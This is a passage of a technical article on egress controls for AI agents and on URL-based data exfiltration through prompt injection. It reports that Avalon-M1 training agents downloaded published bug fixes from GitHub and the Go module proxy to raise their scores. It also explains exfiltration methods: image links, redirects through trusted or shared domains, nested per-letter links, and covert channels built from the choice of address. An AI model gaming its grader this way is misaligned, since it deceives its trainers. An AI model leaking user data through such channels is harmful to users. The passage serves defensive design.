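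Path rules can serve a similar purpose for ordinary web requests. Docker's *Local policy* describes sandboxes that accept such rules, and Codex's local proxy accepts them too. Writing each rule requires knowing how the service structures its URLs, which is much more work than adding a domain.

### What an entry on the list covers

A domain list also needs exact definitions, and products differ on basic ones, such as what an empty list means. Under default deny, an empty list should block all domains, but in the first weeks of Claude Code's sandbox it allowed them all. According to GitHub (2025), the shared library behind the sandbox did not properly enforce network limits when a policy listed no allowed domains. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-66479 and rated "low" severity.

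That rating is hard to reconcile with the effect on a user who had left the list empty to block all traffic. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the sandbox's general release to 20 October 2025 and the fix in Claude Code to 26 November. Security researcher Aonan Guan objected that Anthropic had issued the warning for the library, which few Claude Code users know by name. A team with the affected setting could have run without a working sandbox for five weeks and never learned of it.

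Some other sandbox products are designed to allow traffic when the list of allowed domains is empty. According to Blaxel's *Proxy domains*, an empty list permits every host that no rule forbids. In Docker's cloud sandboxes, the effect depends on the account, according to *Network policies*. With no allow rules, newer accounts block all traffic, but accounts from before Docker changed its default allow everything that no rule denies. An administrator who copies a configuration from one product or account to another can therefore reverse its effect without editing it.

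Mistakes about subdomains are harder to notice. Coder has a firewall that filters agents' requests. Its current *Rules engine documentation* says that `github.com` matches only that exact host, but in the January 2026 version, *Rules Engine*, the same entry also matched `api.github.com` and every other subdomain. The table compares Coder's current rules with those of other products, including GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on code in GitHub's own environment.

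| Product | `example.com` covers | `*.example.com` covers | An empty list means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | That host | Subdomains | Ask the user, or refuse under the strict setting |
| Codex, local version | That host | Subdomains | Refuse |
| Docker, cloud sandboxes | That host | One level of subdomain | Refuse (newer accounts) or allow (older ones) |
| Coder | That host | Any level of subdomain | Refuse |
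| GitHub Copilot | That host and all its subdomains | Not needed | Allow only the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub |

(For Copilot, the last column assumes that the administrator has also turned off GitHub's recommended list.)

Whether a wildcard is safe depends on who controls the subdomains. A company usually controls every name under its own domain, so `*.example.com` leads to one organisation, but a cloud provider gives subdomains to its customers. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that a developer who allows `*.amazonaws.com` to reach one storage folder has also allowed any folder that an attacker rents from Amazon.

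Most of these products combine several lists, which can also surprise people. Typically,

allowed hosts = (list 1 ∪ list 2 ∪ … ∪ list *n*) − denied hosts,

where ∪ joins the lists together. Adding another list of allowed hosts can then only widen access. Docker's cloud sandboxes come with an "Open" policy that permits every host and a "Balanced" one with a selected list. A user who adds Balanced to Open might expect a compromise between the two, but Docker notes that the result still permits everything except explicitly denied hosts.

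### Redirects

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to a different address. If a policy checked only the first address, an attacker could bypass it through any allowed site that redirects to an address the attacker chooses. Claude Code's proxy checks the host of each connection, so a redirect to a new host triggers a new check. If the new host isn't on the allowlist, the user gets a prompt or the request fails.

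This is the right behaviour, but it makes the list of allowed domains longer than its author expects. A download may begin on a software project's site and end on a storage provider's, and the user has to allow both. The storage host's name may change between downloads, so the user may be tempted to add a wildcard, which creates the problem that PromptArmor describes.

The proxy checks the host but not the path, so it doesn't detect a redirect to another path on the same host. It also can't check requests that an allowed service sends from its own machines, and some services will fetch any address a customer gives them. For this reason, Anthropic's fix for Cowork also blocks headers that would make its servers fetch an outside address.

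### Two readings of one host name

In May 2026, SecurityWeek reported a second fault that Guan had found in Claude Code's sandbox. The filter read the whole of a specially written host name, treated it as a subdomain of an allowed domain, and approved it. The operating system stopped reading the name earlier and connected to a host that wasn't allowed. A program in the sandbox could therefore have reached an attacker's server even though the user's policy was correct.

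Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had already found the fault itself. It published the fix in the library's code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Guan complained that Anthropic had neither given the fault a catalogue number nor mentioned it in the release notes. Anthropic's dates explain why it marked the report as a duplicate, but they don't address that complaint. The fault had existed since October, and users who hadn't updated had no reason to think that their lists of allowed domains might not be enforced.

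The general remedy is to interpret the host name only once. The proxy should convert the name to a standard form, refuse it if it contains anything a host name can't contain, and use the converted name for both the check and the connection. If another program interprets the name again, even a well-tested one, an attacker may find a name that the two programs parse differently.

Entries on the list can also be ambiguous. In IPv6, the newer form of internet address, a final group of digits might be part of the address or a port number. When an entry has two readings, Claude Code blocks both if the entry is on the deny list. If the entry is on the allow list, Claude Code accepts only the narrower reading or drops the entry. A mistake then causes a failed connection instead of a leak.

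Claude Code's local proxy, like Codex's, looks up the address behind a permitted name. It refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, but it allows a listed name that leads to a company's private network, which Codex blocks by default. This suits developers who need internal servers, but it relies more on the person who writes the list to choose names carefully.

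### Who may add a domain

How strict an allowlist is also depends on who can change it. GitHub says that organisation owners and repository administrators share control of the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent. Owners can turn the firewall on or off for all repositories or let each repository decide, which is the default. They can also add allowed domains that apply to every repository. Repository administrators can't remove those domains, but they can add their own unless the owners forbid it.

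Copilot's firewall lets administrators allow either a domain or a full URL. A domain entry covers all its subdomains, while a URL entry covers only one scheme (such as `https`), one host, and one path with everything below it. An administrator can therefore use a URL to allow one project's folder on a package server without allowing the others. Domains are shorter to type, so administrators in a hurry will probably use them instead. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request (the agent's proposed change) with the address and the command responsible, which helps the reviewer judge whether a new entry is justified.

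GitHub says the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution. It covers only programs the agent starts through its command line, and GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get around it. The recommended list, which is on by default, also includes Docker Hub and other shared services.

In Claude Code, the user can add a domain to the allowed list by answering a prompt. A project's settings file can also add domains, unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. That file arrives with the code, so its author may be a stranger. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that used a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it reads such settings. The sandbox also stops commands from editing the settings files, since an agent could otherwise extend its own list.

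A company can accept allowed domains only from its administrators. Claude Code has a setting for this, and Docker's *Organization policies* describes a similar arrangement. Once a company enforces a policy in Docker, a developer's own allow rules stop working, but their deny rules still apply. This makes sense because a mistaken allow rule can leak data, while a mistaken deny rule interrupts work. Developers can still approve a destination that the company has marked as needing approval.

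### Choosing domains

Anthropic's basic advice is to allow only the domains the agent needs, because it can send data to any domain on the list. That is sound, but it doesn't help when a necessary domain is also shared. A sample rule in Docker's *Policies* allows `github.com` and package download sites, as many programmers would. Several of the shared services it allows are also on Codex's common list.

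PromptArmor suggests asking, before allowing a domain, how an attacker might receive data through it. The attacker might own the domain or rent a subdomain that a wildcard would match. The domain's service might accept uploads with anyone's API key. It might also host forms or other pages that send whatever they receive to their creator.

The support agent needs access to `tickets.example`, the domain of its outside ticket service. If the service has other customers, one of them could be the attacker, even if the service's owner is trustworthy. The company should check whether a request with a different API key would create a ticket in another customer's account. If so, the proxy should insert the company's key and refuse any request that arrives with a different one.

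When a service offers no such distinction, the company can keep its domain off the list and give the agent a narrow tool instead. The tool runs outside the sandbox, holds the credential, and carries out only the operations the company has chosen. Anthropic recommends this for services such as Git hosting, and it avoids the need to decrypt the agent's traffic. However, the company has to write and maintain a tool for each service, and the text the agent passes to the tool can still contain private data.

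## ChatGPT and Claude web browsing: read requests that carry data out

A coding agent can do much of its work with a few dozen domains, but ChatGPT and Claude may need any site to answer users' questions. Both assistants can also hold private data, such as memories of past conversations. Fetching a page normally uses GET, so a read-only method limit like the one in Codex would not stop page requests from leaking data. OpenAI and Anthropic instead restrict which exact URLs the assistants may open.

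### Data in a web address

A GET request can carry data in its URL, as the injected "verification" link would have done with a customer's name and email. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of a URL that begins `https://attacker.example/collect?data=` and ends with private data that a misled model has added. The attacker reads the data in the server's log, even if no page exists at that URL.

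The user doesn't have to click anything either. ChatGPT can include an image in an answer by writing a short code containing the image's address. The user's app then sends that address to the server to fetch the image. Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that planted instructions could use such images to steal conversations. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it that May by generally preventing images from loading.

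OpenAI released its first fix in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the image's address to a checking service called `url_safe`, which returned true or false. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and that nine passed. The iPhone app lacked the check because OpenAI had built it into the web app rather than into its own servers.

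### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

OpenAI considered letting the agent open links only to well-known sites, but rejected this as a complete solution because many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. People also visit many less popular sites, so a strict list would cause frequent false alarms, and users would learn to click through them.

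The security company Tenable had already found the first problem in ChatGPT. It told OpenAI in December 2024 that `bing.com` links passed the `url_safe` check even though they forwarded visitors to other sites (Tenable, 2025). Checking the domain again after each redirect, as Claude Code's proxy does, would stop the agent from reaching an unlisted site but would not solve the second problem.

The older check also trusted `windows.net`, a shared domain where Microsoft's cloud customers can rent storage. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that an attacker could open a storage account there and read the data from its logs, without needing a redirect. Rehberger dates OpenAI's fix to around August 2025.

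A longer list makes this worse, since a list that suited a general assistant would have to include many more shared services.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

OpenAI also tried a rule that let ChatGPT open a link exactly as it found it but not change or add to it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that data could still leak if an attacker supplied ready-made addresses and the model chose among them. OpenAI responded by restricting links found in emails. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, an Ars Technica article from January 2026, ChatGPT could then open such a link only if it appeared in a well-known public index or the user had provided it in the chat.

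Later that month, OpenAI described the general form of the rule:

1. A crawler, a program that visits public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, OpenAI compares it with the crawler's record.
3. If the record contains exactly that address, the agent opens it without asking.
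4. If not, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning, and the address opens only if the user chooses to proceed.

The match must be exact because any variable part of an address can hold data. If the crawler has recorded `example.com/article`, the agent can open that page, but `example.com/article?reader=maria` needs its own entry. As Rehberger understands it, an address the user types into the chat also counts as safe for that session.

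The rule works because the crawler finds addresses independently of users' conversations. An address that existed before the conversation and wasn't derived from the user's data is unlikely to contain that data. If OpenAI had built the record from addresses that ChatGPT had opened, a single leak would put a private address on it.

The exact-match rule also removes most of the danger from redirects. With a domain list, an attacker can hide private data in the first address and have the trusted site pass it on. Under the exact-match rule, the first address contains no private data, so the server has none to pass on. An exception is a request with a login cookie, which may identify the user to the server.

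OpenAI therefore doesn't need to recognise private data. In the decision function, it treats the data class *c* as public for a recorded address and unknown for any other. This works for a simple page request because the model writes almost nothing except the address. It would not work for a POST, whose body can contain new text even when the address is public.

### What OpenAI guarantees

OpenAI says the rule aims to prevent the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The word "quietly" excludes requests the user has approved after a warning, and "through the URL itself" excludes whatever a server can infer from which public address the agent picks, or when. OpenAI adds that the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from containing harmful instructions, so a planted instruction can still distort the agent's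 answer.

The rule is a backstop for when the model has already been fooled. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to steal conversation data fail because ChatGPT refuses to cooperate. But outside researchers reported an attack in 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing, using an email that posed as a follow-up about restructuring materials. OpenAI also found that filters for malicious text usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

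Instructions to the model are fragile too. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested attacks that reworded requests for a secret. A confidentiality instruction that covered the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% with an instruction that named specific behaviours and left out that phrase. The study also found no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, though the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when called directly through OpenAI's API. That looks like good evidence for the product's defences as a whole, but the researchers could not see inside the product and don't credit any one defence. With only 48 trials, the result is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

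A rule about addresses protects users only where the software applies it. Rehberger found places where OpenAI had not added the earlier check, including its Mac and iPhone apps, and warns that some of the company's developers may not know about the new one. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs Unpatched Data Exfiltration* describes a customer's application that had blocked a malicious answer. When someone opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the answer and loaded its image, which sent the private data to the attacker.

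### Claude's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic introduced a web fetch tool for developers in September 2025, and Willison (2025) singled out its approach to safety as interesting. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude may not construct addresses itself and can open only those that the user provided or that earlier searches and fetches returned.

If an attacker plants an instruction for Claude to append the user's answers to the attacker's URL and open it, the tool blocks the request because the resulting URL has never appeared in the conversation. This check doesn't depend on detecting whether the instruction is malicious.

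In July, Willison (2026) reported a gap that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's chat product, which could also follow links inside pages it had fetched. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter, and persuaded Claude to spell out private details by following the links. Every address came from a fetched page, as the rule required, but Claude's path through the site revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the same address would have seen nothing odd.

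Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and did not pay Paul a reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the chat product's fetch tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

The tool for developers is still looser by default. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition of the documentation from November 2026, the tool accepts addresses from earlier fetches unless the developer excludes them with the `url_sources` setting. It also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. If one of those tools runs code that Claude wrote and returns its output, Claude can print a new address and then open it. Anthropic describes this case and shows how to exclude such a tool.

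| Where the address comes from | ChatGPT, rule of January 2026 | Claude's chat product, after the repair | Claude's tool for developers, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| A search returned it | Opens if publicly recorded | Opens | Opens |
| A fetched page links to it | Opens if publicly recorded | Refused | Opens |
| The model composed it | Opens if publicly recorded | Refused | Refused |

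(An address that fits several rows opens if any of them permits it. ChatGPT may show a warning for an address that is not on record.)

Paul's approach would have been harder against OpenAI's rule. A site that spells out ten letters through nested links needs about 141 trillion addresses (26¹⁰) for the last letter alone, and no crawler will record them all. A server can generate such pages on request, so they worked against a rule that allowed any link a page had offered. Claude's repaired rule also blocks the nested links, but it stops Claude from following an ordinary link to a source, so Claude has to find the page by searching.

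The condition that the user provided the address is weaker in a developer's application than in a chat. An application that summarises email might put the whole email into the user's message, including a stranger's links, and the tool would accept all of them. Anthropic's tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters and those that seem to include a password or API key, unless the key appears in the user's message or the developer's instructions.

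### How much a choice of address can reveal

Suppose an attacker has *N* permitted addresses on a server and can read its log. The model can't alter any of the addresses, but it can choose which one to open, and the choice can depend on private data. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. One choice among *N* addresses conveys

information per request ≤ log₂ *N* bits,

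with equality when all *N* choices are equally likely. For *N* = 36, enough for every letter and digit, this is about 5.2 bits, or one character per request.

OpenAI's paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this leak, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger had described the idea in 2023 and points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 recorded pages already. An attacker could also use thousands of pages, but each doubling adds only one bit per request, so a thousand pages give about 10 bits.

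By comparison, if the model could write 200 characters of an address freely, using 64 different symbols, one request could convey 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits. The exact-match rule with 36 addresses cuts this by a factor of more than 200. How much protection that gives depends on the size of the secret:

| Private data | Information | Fewest requests with 36 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 |
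| A random four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 3 |
| Ten random letters and digits | 51.7 bits | 10 |
| A random 128-bit key | 128 bits | 25 |

The rule protects files much better than single facts, some of which are very sensitive. Leaking a long document would take thousands of requests, which someone would probably notice, but leaking a medical diagnosis chosen from a short list might take only one.

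An agent can reveal such a fact without being told to. In one test in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a page offers one link for each task the agent might be working on. The agent opens the link relevant to its task, so the site's owner learns which task it was. With four possible tasks, a single request reveals 2 bits. People also reveal their interests to websites through the links they open, but an agent may choose a link based on an email or a medical record that its user would never have discussed with the site.

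The formula also counts only the choice of address. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists other signals, including the time between requests and whether the agent makes a request at all. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) concludes that a defender can't prove nothing leaks, because the choice of whether to send already conveys one bit. It aims to make the channel's capacity too small for stealing a key or a customer record to be practical, and to measure what remains.

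### Caching, repeated visits and request limits

An agent that chooses among *N* addresses for each request can convey at most *R* × log₂ *N* bits through those choices over *R* requests. A defender can reduce this amount by limiting the number of requests or by making some of them uninformative.

Rehberger suggests that the assistant's operator could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes or forbid the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. With a cached copy, the agent can reread a page without sending another request to the attacker's server. Either measure breaks the simplest code, in which each address stands for one letter, as soon as a word repeats a letter.

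The effect on the theoretical maximum is modest at first. The table assumes ten requests and 36 addresses.

| Conditions | Most that the choices can convey |
|---|---|
| Repeats allowed | 51.7 bits |
| No repeats | 49.7 bits |
| No repeats, and the attacker can't tell the order | 27.9 bits |

The second row is log₂(36 × 35 × … × 27), and the third is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose ten addresses from 36. The third row matters because requests may arrive out of order, as Rehberger noted in 2023. A ban on repeats reduces the leak more over a long session. Once the agent has opened all 36 addresses, the attacker has received at most about 138 bits from their order and gets no more, whereas without the ban the total keeps growing. An attacker with more recorded pages can raise this limit.

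A limit on requests is more dependable because halving *R* halves the maximum, however many addresses the attacker has prepared. In 2023 Rehberger advised OpenAI to display no more than a handful of images per answer. Anthropic's fetch tool has a setting for this, `max_uses`, but no default limit. Failed fetches sensibly count towards the limit, since a server receives the address even when it returns an error. But the limit applies to a single turn, so the agent gets a new allowance when the user replies. Research that involves reading fifty pages also needs a high limit, and fifty choices among 36 addresses could convey about 258 bits.

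Anthropic's tool caches pages by default, which can make its results out of date. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes an error that caching probably caused. Claude insisted that Slack's documentation gave a limit of 101 rows, when the current page listed 201. Developers can turn the cache off, but every fetch then contacts the site again.

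OpenAI offers the strictest version of caching as an option called Lockdown Mode. Browsing then uses only stored copies, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* states that no live requests leave the company's own network. An attacker's server therefore can't learn anything from which pages ChatGPT opens. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be old or missing, ChatGPT may not show images from the web, and the deep research and agent features are off. OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, partly because connected apps may be able to send it out. It recommends the mode for people who handle sensitive data, not for everyone.

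### The cost of warnings

An exact-match rule will block many harmless addresses, such as a page published an hour ago that may not be on record yet, or search results for an unusual query that may never be recorded. In these cases, OpenAI can ask the user or send the agent to another site, where the only downside for the user is a possibly worse answer.

The warning is that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. The user also sees the address, with options to copy or open it. In March 2026, OpenAI said that this mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation. OpenAI uses Safe Url in ordinary chats, the deep research feature and Atlas, its web browser.

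Asking about a single request is safer than asking about a domain, because wrongly approving one address leaks only what is in that address, while wrongly approving a domain allows every later request to it. But asking more often can make users pay less attention, as happened with Claude Code's prompts. OpenAI doesn't report how often users see its warning or proceed past it. Its case for the public-address rule over a list of trusted sites depends partly on those figures, because the rule was supposed to reduce false alarms.

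Most people would notice their own email address at the end of a link, but few would recognise it in encoded form. A URL that ends in a single letter looks harmless even if that letter is the fourth in a password. The warning is therefore most useful when the request contains readable data that the user did not expect. When the agent can finish the task another way, refusing the URL without asking the user is probably better.

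The small software company's support agent works unattended, so it has no user to ask when an address isn't on record. It could still use the public-address rule to read documentation if the rule refused all such addresses. That would block the injected "verification" link, because no crawler has recorded an address that ends with this customer's name and email. It would also block the agent from reading an existing ticket at `tickets.example/v2/tickets/4812`, which is private and so isn't in any public index. The company would need a separate rule for the ticket service that specifies the host, path and method.

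## The Avalon-M1 training sandboxes: rules on host, path and method

In 2026 the AI company General Reasoning wrote rules on host, path and method while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that works as a team of up to nine agents. The company worried more about what the agents might download than about what they might send, but the same kind of rule can handle either problem.

### Tasks with published answers

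General Reasoning trained the Avalon-M1 model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks and what went wrong with them. Many of the coding tasks come from real open-source projects. The agent gets a copy of a project from before its developers fixed a bug, and hidden tests grade the agent's own fix. Because the developers' fix is public, an agent can download it and score well without solving anything, and training then reinforces the downloading.

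The company turned the network off where it could. But some tasks need software packages or pre-trained models, and setting up a task involves cloning repositories and installing their dependencies.

At first the agents could cheat without the network. In a task collection called OpenSWE, the sandbox held the project's full Git history, including commits made after the task's starting point, so one Git command could reveal the fix. General Reasoning rebuilt the repositories without the later commits. An audit of 66 sessions (attempts at a task) found that agents then went to GitHub for the same code.

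| OpenSWE sessions in the audit | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched the project or the published fix from GitHub | 24 | 0.58 |
| Did not | 42 | 0.05 |

The 24 sessions earned about 87% of the total reward (24 × 0.58 = 13.9, out of 16.0). In SWE-rebench V2, another collection, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. The agents chose whether to fetch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as task difficulty, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

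Most of the controls described so far would have let these fetches through. The fetches can use GET, which satisfies Codex's method limit, and `github.com` is on Codex's common list. ChatGPT's rule would allow any public page that its crawler had recorded. The requests need not contain private data. The unwanted content is in the reply, which the decision function does not take as an argument. A rule on the path can substitute for that argument if the rule's author knows where the unwanted content is.

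### An ordered list

General Reasoning's remedy was to give each sandbox its own policy, enforced by an egress proxy. The policy starts with a list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and method. It then has presets for common package registries (Python, Ubuntu, npm, Go and Rust) and for the servers that deliver files for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The proxy denies any other request by default.

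In an ordered list, the first rule that matches a request normally settles it. If the rules are *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, then

decision(*h*, *p*, *m*) = the effect (allow or deny) of *r*ᵢ, where *i* is the smallest number for which *r*ᵢ matches; deny if no rule matches.

The proxy uses TLS interception to check each request inside the encrypted connection. It answers a forbidden request with HTTP status 403 and a reason, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a reply that never comes. This saves working time in each session, which had a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five during training. The reason may also help an agent work out which routes are still open, though it could learn much of that by trying them.

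### Three requests in a Go task

Programs written in Go usually download libraries, called modules, from a public server at `proxy.golang.org`. Many tasks need access to that host, but Zarov and colleagues point out that it also serves any later commit of the task's own repository, under a generated version number called a pseudo-version. The agent can therefore get the fix without contacting GitHub. Forks, which are copies of a project under other owners' names, carry the same releases.

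Suppose that the task's repository is `github.com/acme/queue` and that it has one fork, `github.com/rivera/queue`. A short policy for the task could look like this, with `**` standing for any remaining part of the path:

| Rule | Effect | Host | Path | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | `proxy.golang.org` | `/github.com/acme/queue/**` | All |
| 2 | Deny | `proxy.golang.org` | `/github.com/rivera/queue/**` | All |
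| 3 (Go preset) | Allow | `proxy.golang.org` | All | GET, HEAD |
| 4 (default) | Deny | All | All | All |

The next table evaluates three GET requests, first with the rules in this order and then with the preset moved to the top.

| Request | Order above | Preset first |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated library: `proxy.golang.org/golang.org/x/text/@v/v0.14.0.zip` | Allowed by rule 3 | Allowed |
| A later commit of the task's project: `proxy.golang.org/github.com/acme/queue/@v/v1.4.3-0.20260914101500-3f9c1ab27d44.zip` | Denied by rule 1 | Allowed |
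| The published fix on GitHub: `github.com/acme/queue/pull/812.diff` | Denied by rule 4 | Denied |

Rules 1 and 3 both match the second request, so their order determines the result. If the preset came first, rules 1 and 2 could never block a GET, even though they would still appear in the policy. General Reasoning therefore puts its deny rules ahead of the preset.

An ordered list can also express exceptions. If the project depends on an old release of itself, such as version 1.4.2, the author can first allow that release by its exact path, then deny the rest of the project, and finally apply the preset.

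Within the module server, though, the policy allows everything except known bad paths, which is the approach that default deny is supposed to avoid. Rule 3 would let through a fork that nobody listed, or a copy of the fixed code included in another module. A stricter policy would allow only the modules the project already uses, but then the agents couldn't try a new library.

Other registries need similar care. The next release of a Python project usually contains the fix, and the agent can request that release by name from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. In machine-learning tasks, General Reasoning allows PyPI and model downloads but blocks Hugging Face datasets, which presumably could contain the answers. Zarov and colleagues conclude, "Network access is a policy, not a switch." They report no fetch rates from after the new rules took effect, so their figures show how serious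 the problem was but not how well the rules solved it.

### From setup to the agents' first command

Setup has to clone the repository that the agents must not download again, so General Reasoning runs setup under one policy and switches to a tighter one before the agents' first command. Codex's cloud version also has separate network rules for setup, but General Reasoning can specify hosts, paths and methods for each phase, and it can loosen the policy again if grading needs the network.

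A program started during setup might keep using an open connection to GitHub after the policy changes. To prevent this, General Reasoning's proxy closes every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply, and checks each new request against the new policy. The call that changes the policy returns only once the old connections are closed and the new policy is in force, so the environment can wait for it before starting the agents.

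Loosening the policy for grading is risky because a process that the agents left running could open a new connection under the wider rules. The environment would have to stop such processes first.

### Logging before blocking

The proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests a policy would deny but lets them through. An operator can use it to find missing rules before they break tasks. For example, if a project downloads test data from a host the policy doesn't allow, the request would appear in the log and the task would still work.

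Agents can still download solutions while the policy only logs requests. General Reasoning can tolerate that for a while, because it can identify those sessions and leave them out of training. A company whose agent handles customer records can't undo a leak, so it should run the support agent's log-only trial with invented customers and start blocking before it connects the real database.

### OpenShell's rules for programs

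OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, also has rules on hosts, paths and methods, but each rule names the programs it applies to. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a policy consists of named blocks, each listing destinations and programs, and a connection succeeds only if its destination and program match entries in the same block. An example in an earlier edition lets `pip` and `uv`, which install Python packages, connect to PyPI. `curl` can't connect there unless another block allows it.

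To identify the program, the proxy asks the operating system which file the process is running and looks at the processes that started it. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, the proxy also computes a fingerprint of the file when the program first connects and refuses later connections if the file has changed. A program that an attacker replaced before its first connection would pass this check.

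A program rule also applies to everything the program does. The full example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives three programs read-only access to GitHub's API, including `node`, which runs JavaScript. Any script the agent writes for `node` would presumably have the same access. The PyPI example would not have helped General Reasoning much either, because `pip` can download a project's next release as easily as any other package. Program rules are more useful in a case like the support agent's, where the company could let its ticket tool contact the ticket service and deny that access to the command line.

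In OpenShell, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, so the Go example would work with its rules in any order. This is safer when several people contribute rules, but it makes exceptions harder to write. A rule that denies all of `/github.com/acme/queue/` would also block the old release that the project needs, and no allow rule could restore it.

OpenShell's path patterns can start with a wildcard, so cloning doesn't need the separate rules for each repository that Codex requires. A rule for POST on `/**/git-upload-pack` and another for the GET request that precedes it allow cloning from every repository on a host.

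Operators can change an OpenShell policy while the sandbox is running, and OpenShell closes the connections made under the old one. If the new policy fails validation in the sandbox, the sandbox blocks all new connections by default, but an operator can configure it to keep the last valid policy instead. That setting would be dangerous at the end of setup, when the last valid policy is the looser setup policy. Even under the default setting, the old policy stays in force if OpenShell's central service rejects the new one before sending it to the sandbox. Whoever starts the agent should therefore first wait for confirmation that the new policy has loaded, which OpenShell's update command can provide.

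### Coder's shorter syntax

Coder uses a simpler format. Each rule is one line with up to three parts: a method, a domain and a path. A request is allowed if it matches at least one rule and denied by default if it matches none.

| System | A request gets through if | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1 sandboxes | The first matching rule is an allow rule | Yes |
| OpenShell | An allow rule matches the request and program, and no deny rule matches | No |
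| Coder | Any rule matches | No |

Without deny rules, Coder's format can't express "every Go module except this one". The author would have to list the permitted modules. For a service with only a few permitted operations, that is no loss. Two lines are enough for the support agent to create tickets and read existing ones:

```
method=POST domain=tickets.example path=/v2/tickets
method=GET domain=tickets.example path=/v2/tickets/*
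```

A DELETE request fails because neither line permits it. The `*` at the end of a path matches one or more further parts, so the second line also covers `/v2/tickets/4812/attachments`, which the company may not have intended. A Coder rule can't restrict the query string. If the ticket service sent a copy of each ticket to an address in the query string, an injected instruction could add an attacker's address and the request would still match the first line. OpenShell can limit the values of a query parameter. But its method and path rules, like Coder's, would let through a ticket with a customer's birthdate in the body.

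Coder's *Agent Firewall* describes an audit log that records each decision with the method, the full address and, for allowed requests, the matching rule. Administrators can use it to find unneeded rules. The log also keeps any private data that an agent put in an address, so it needs protection. The same page says `domain=github.com` covers subdomains, but Coder's rules documentation says it doesn't, so administrators should test such an entry before relying on it.

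### Making sure the rules apply

General Reasoning's agents have root access in their sandbox, so they can change almost any file in it, including the tools that a check inside the sandbox would use. The company therefore keeps the network rules outside the sandbox, where nothing inside it can change them. The rules are in the proxy and in the network settings of Kubernetes, the software that runs the sandboxes.

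Operators also have to check that the rules are in force. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on another sandbox service for training agents, reports a live check of six pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes manages together) labelled as having no outbound access. All six reached the internet, because only a modified version of the service installed the necessary rules. The service now refuses the label unless it also installs the rules. In another check, an unrelated pod could run commands in sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, so the developers had to restrict incoming connections as well. Together, the two restrictions raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, a small delay for sessions that last hours.

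Some traffic can avoid the proxy's rules. Before a program connects to a host, it normally looks up the host's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and the name it looks up can contain data. NVIDIA warns that when an OpenShell policy allows direct connections to a wildcard domain, a malicious program can leak data through lookups of names under that domain. By default, Coder avoids this by giving the agent a dummy lookup service. Under one of Coder's two isolation methods, however, a program can bypass the proxy by connecting to an outside server on the port number the proxy uses.

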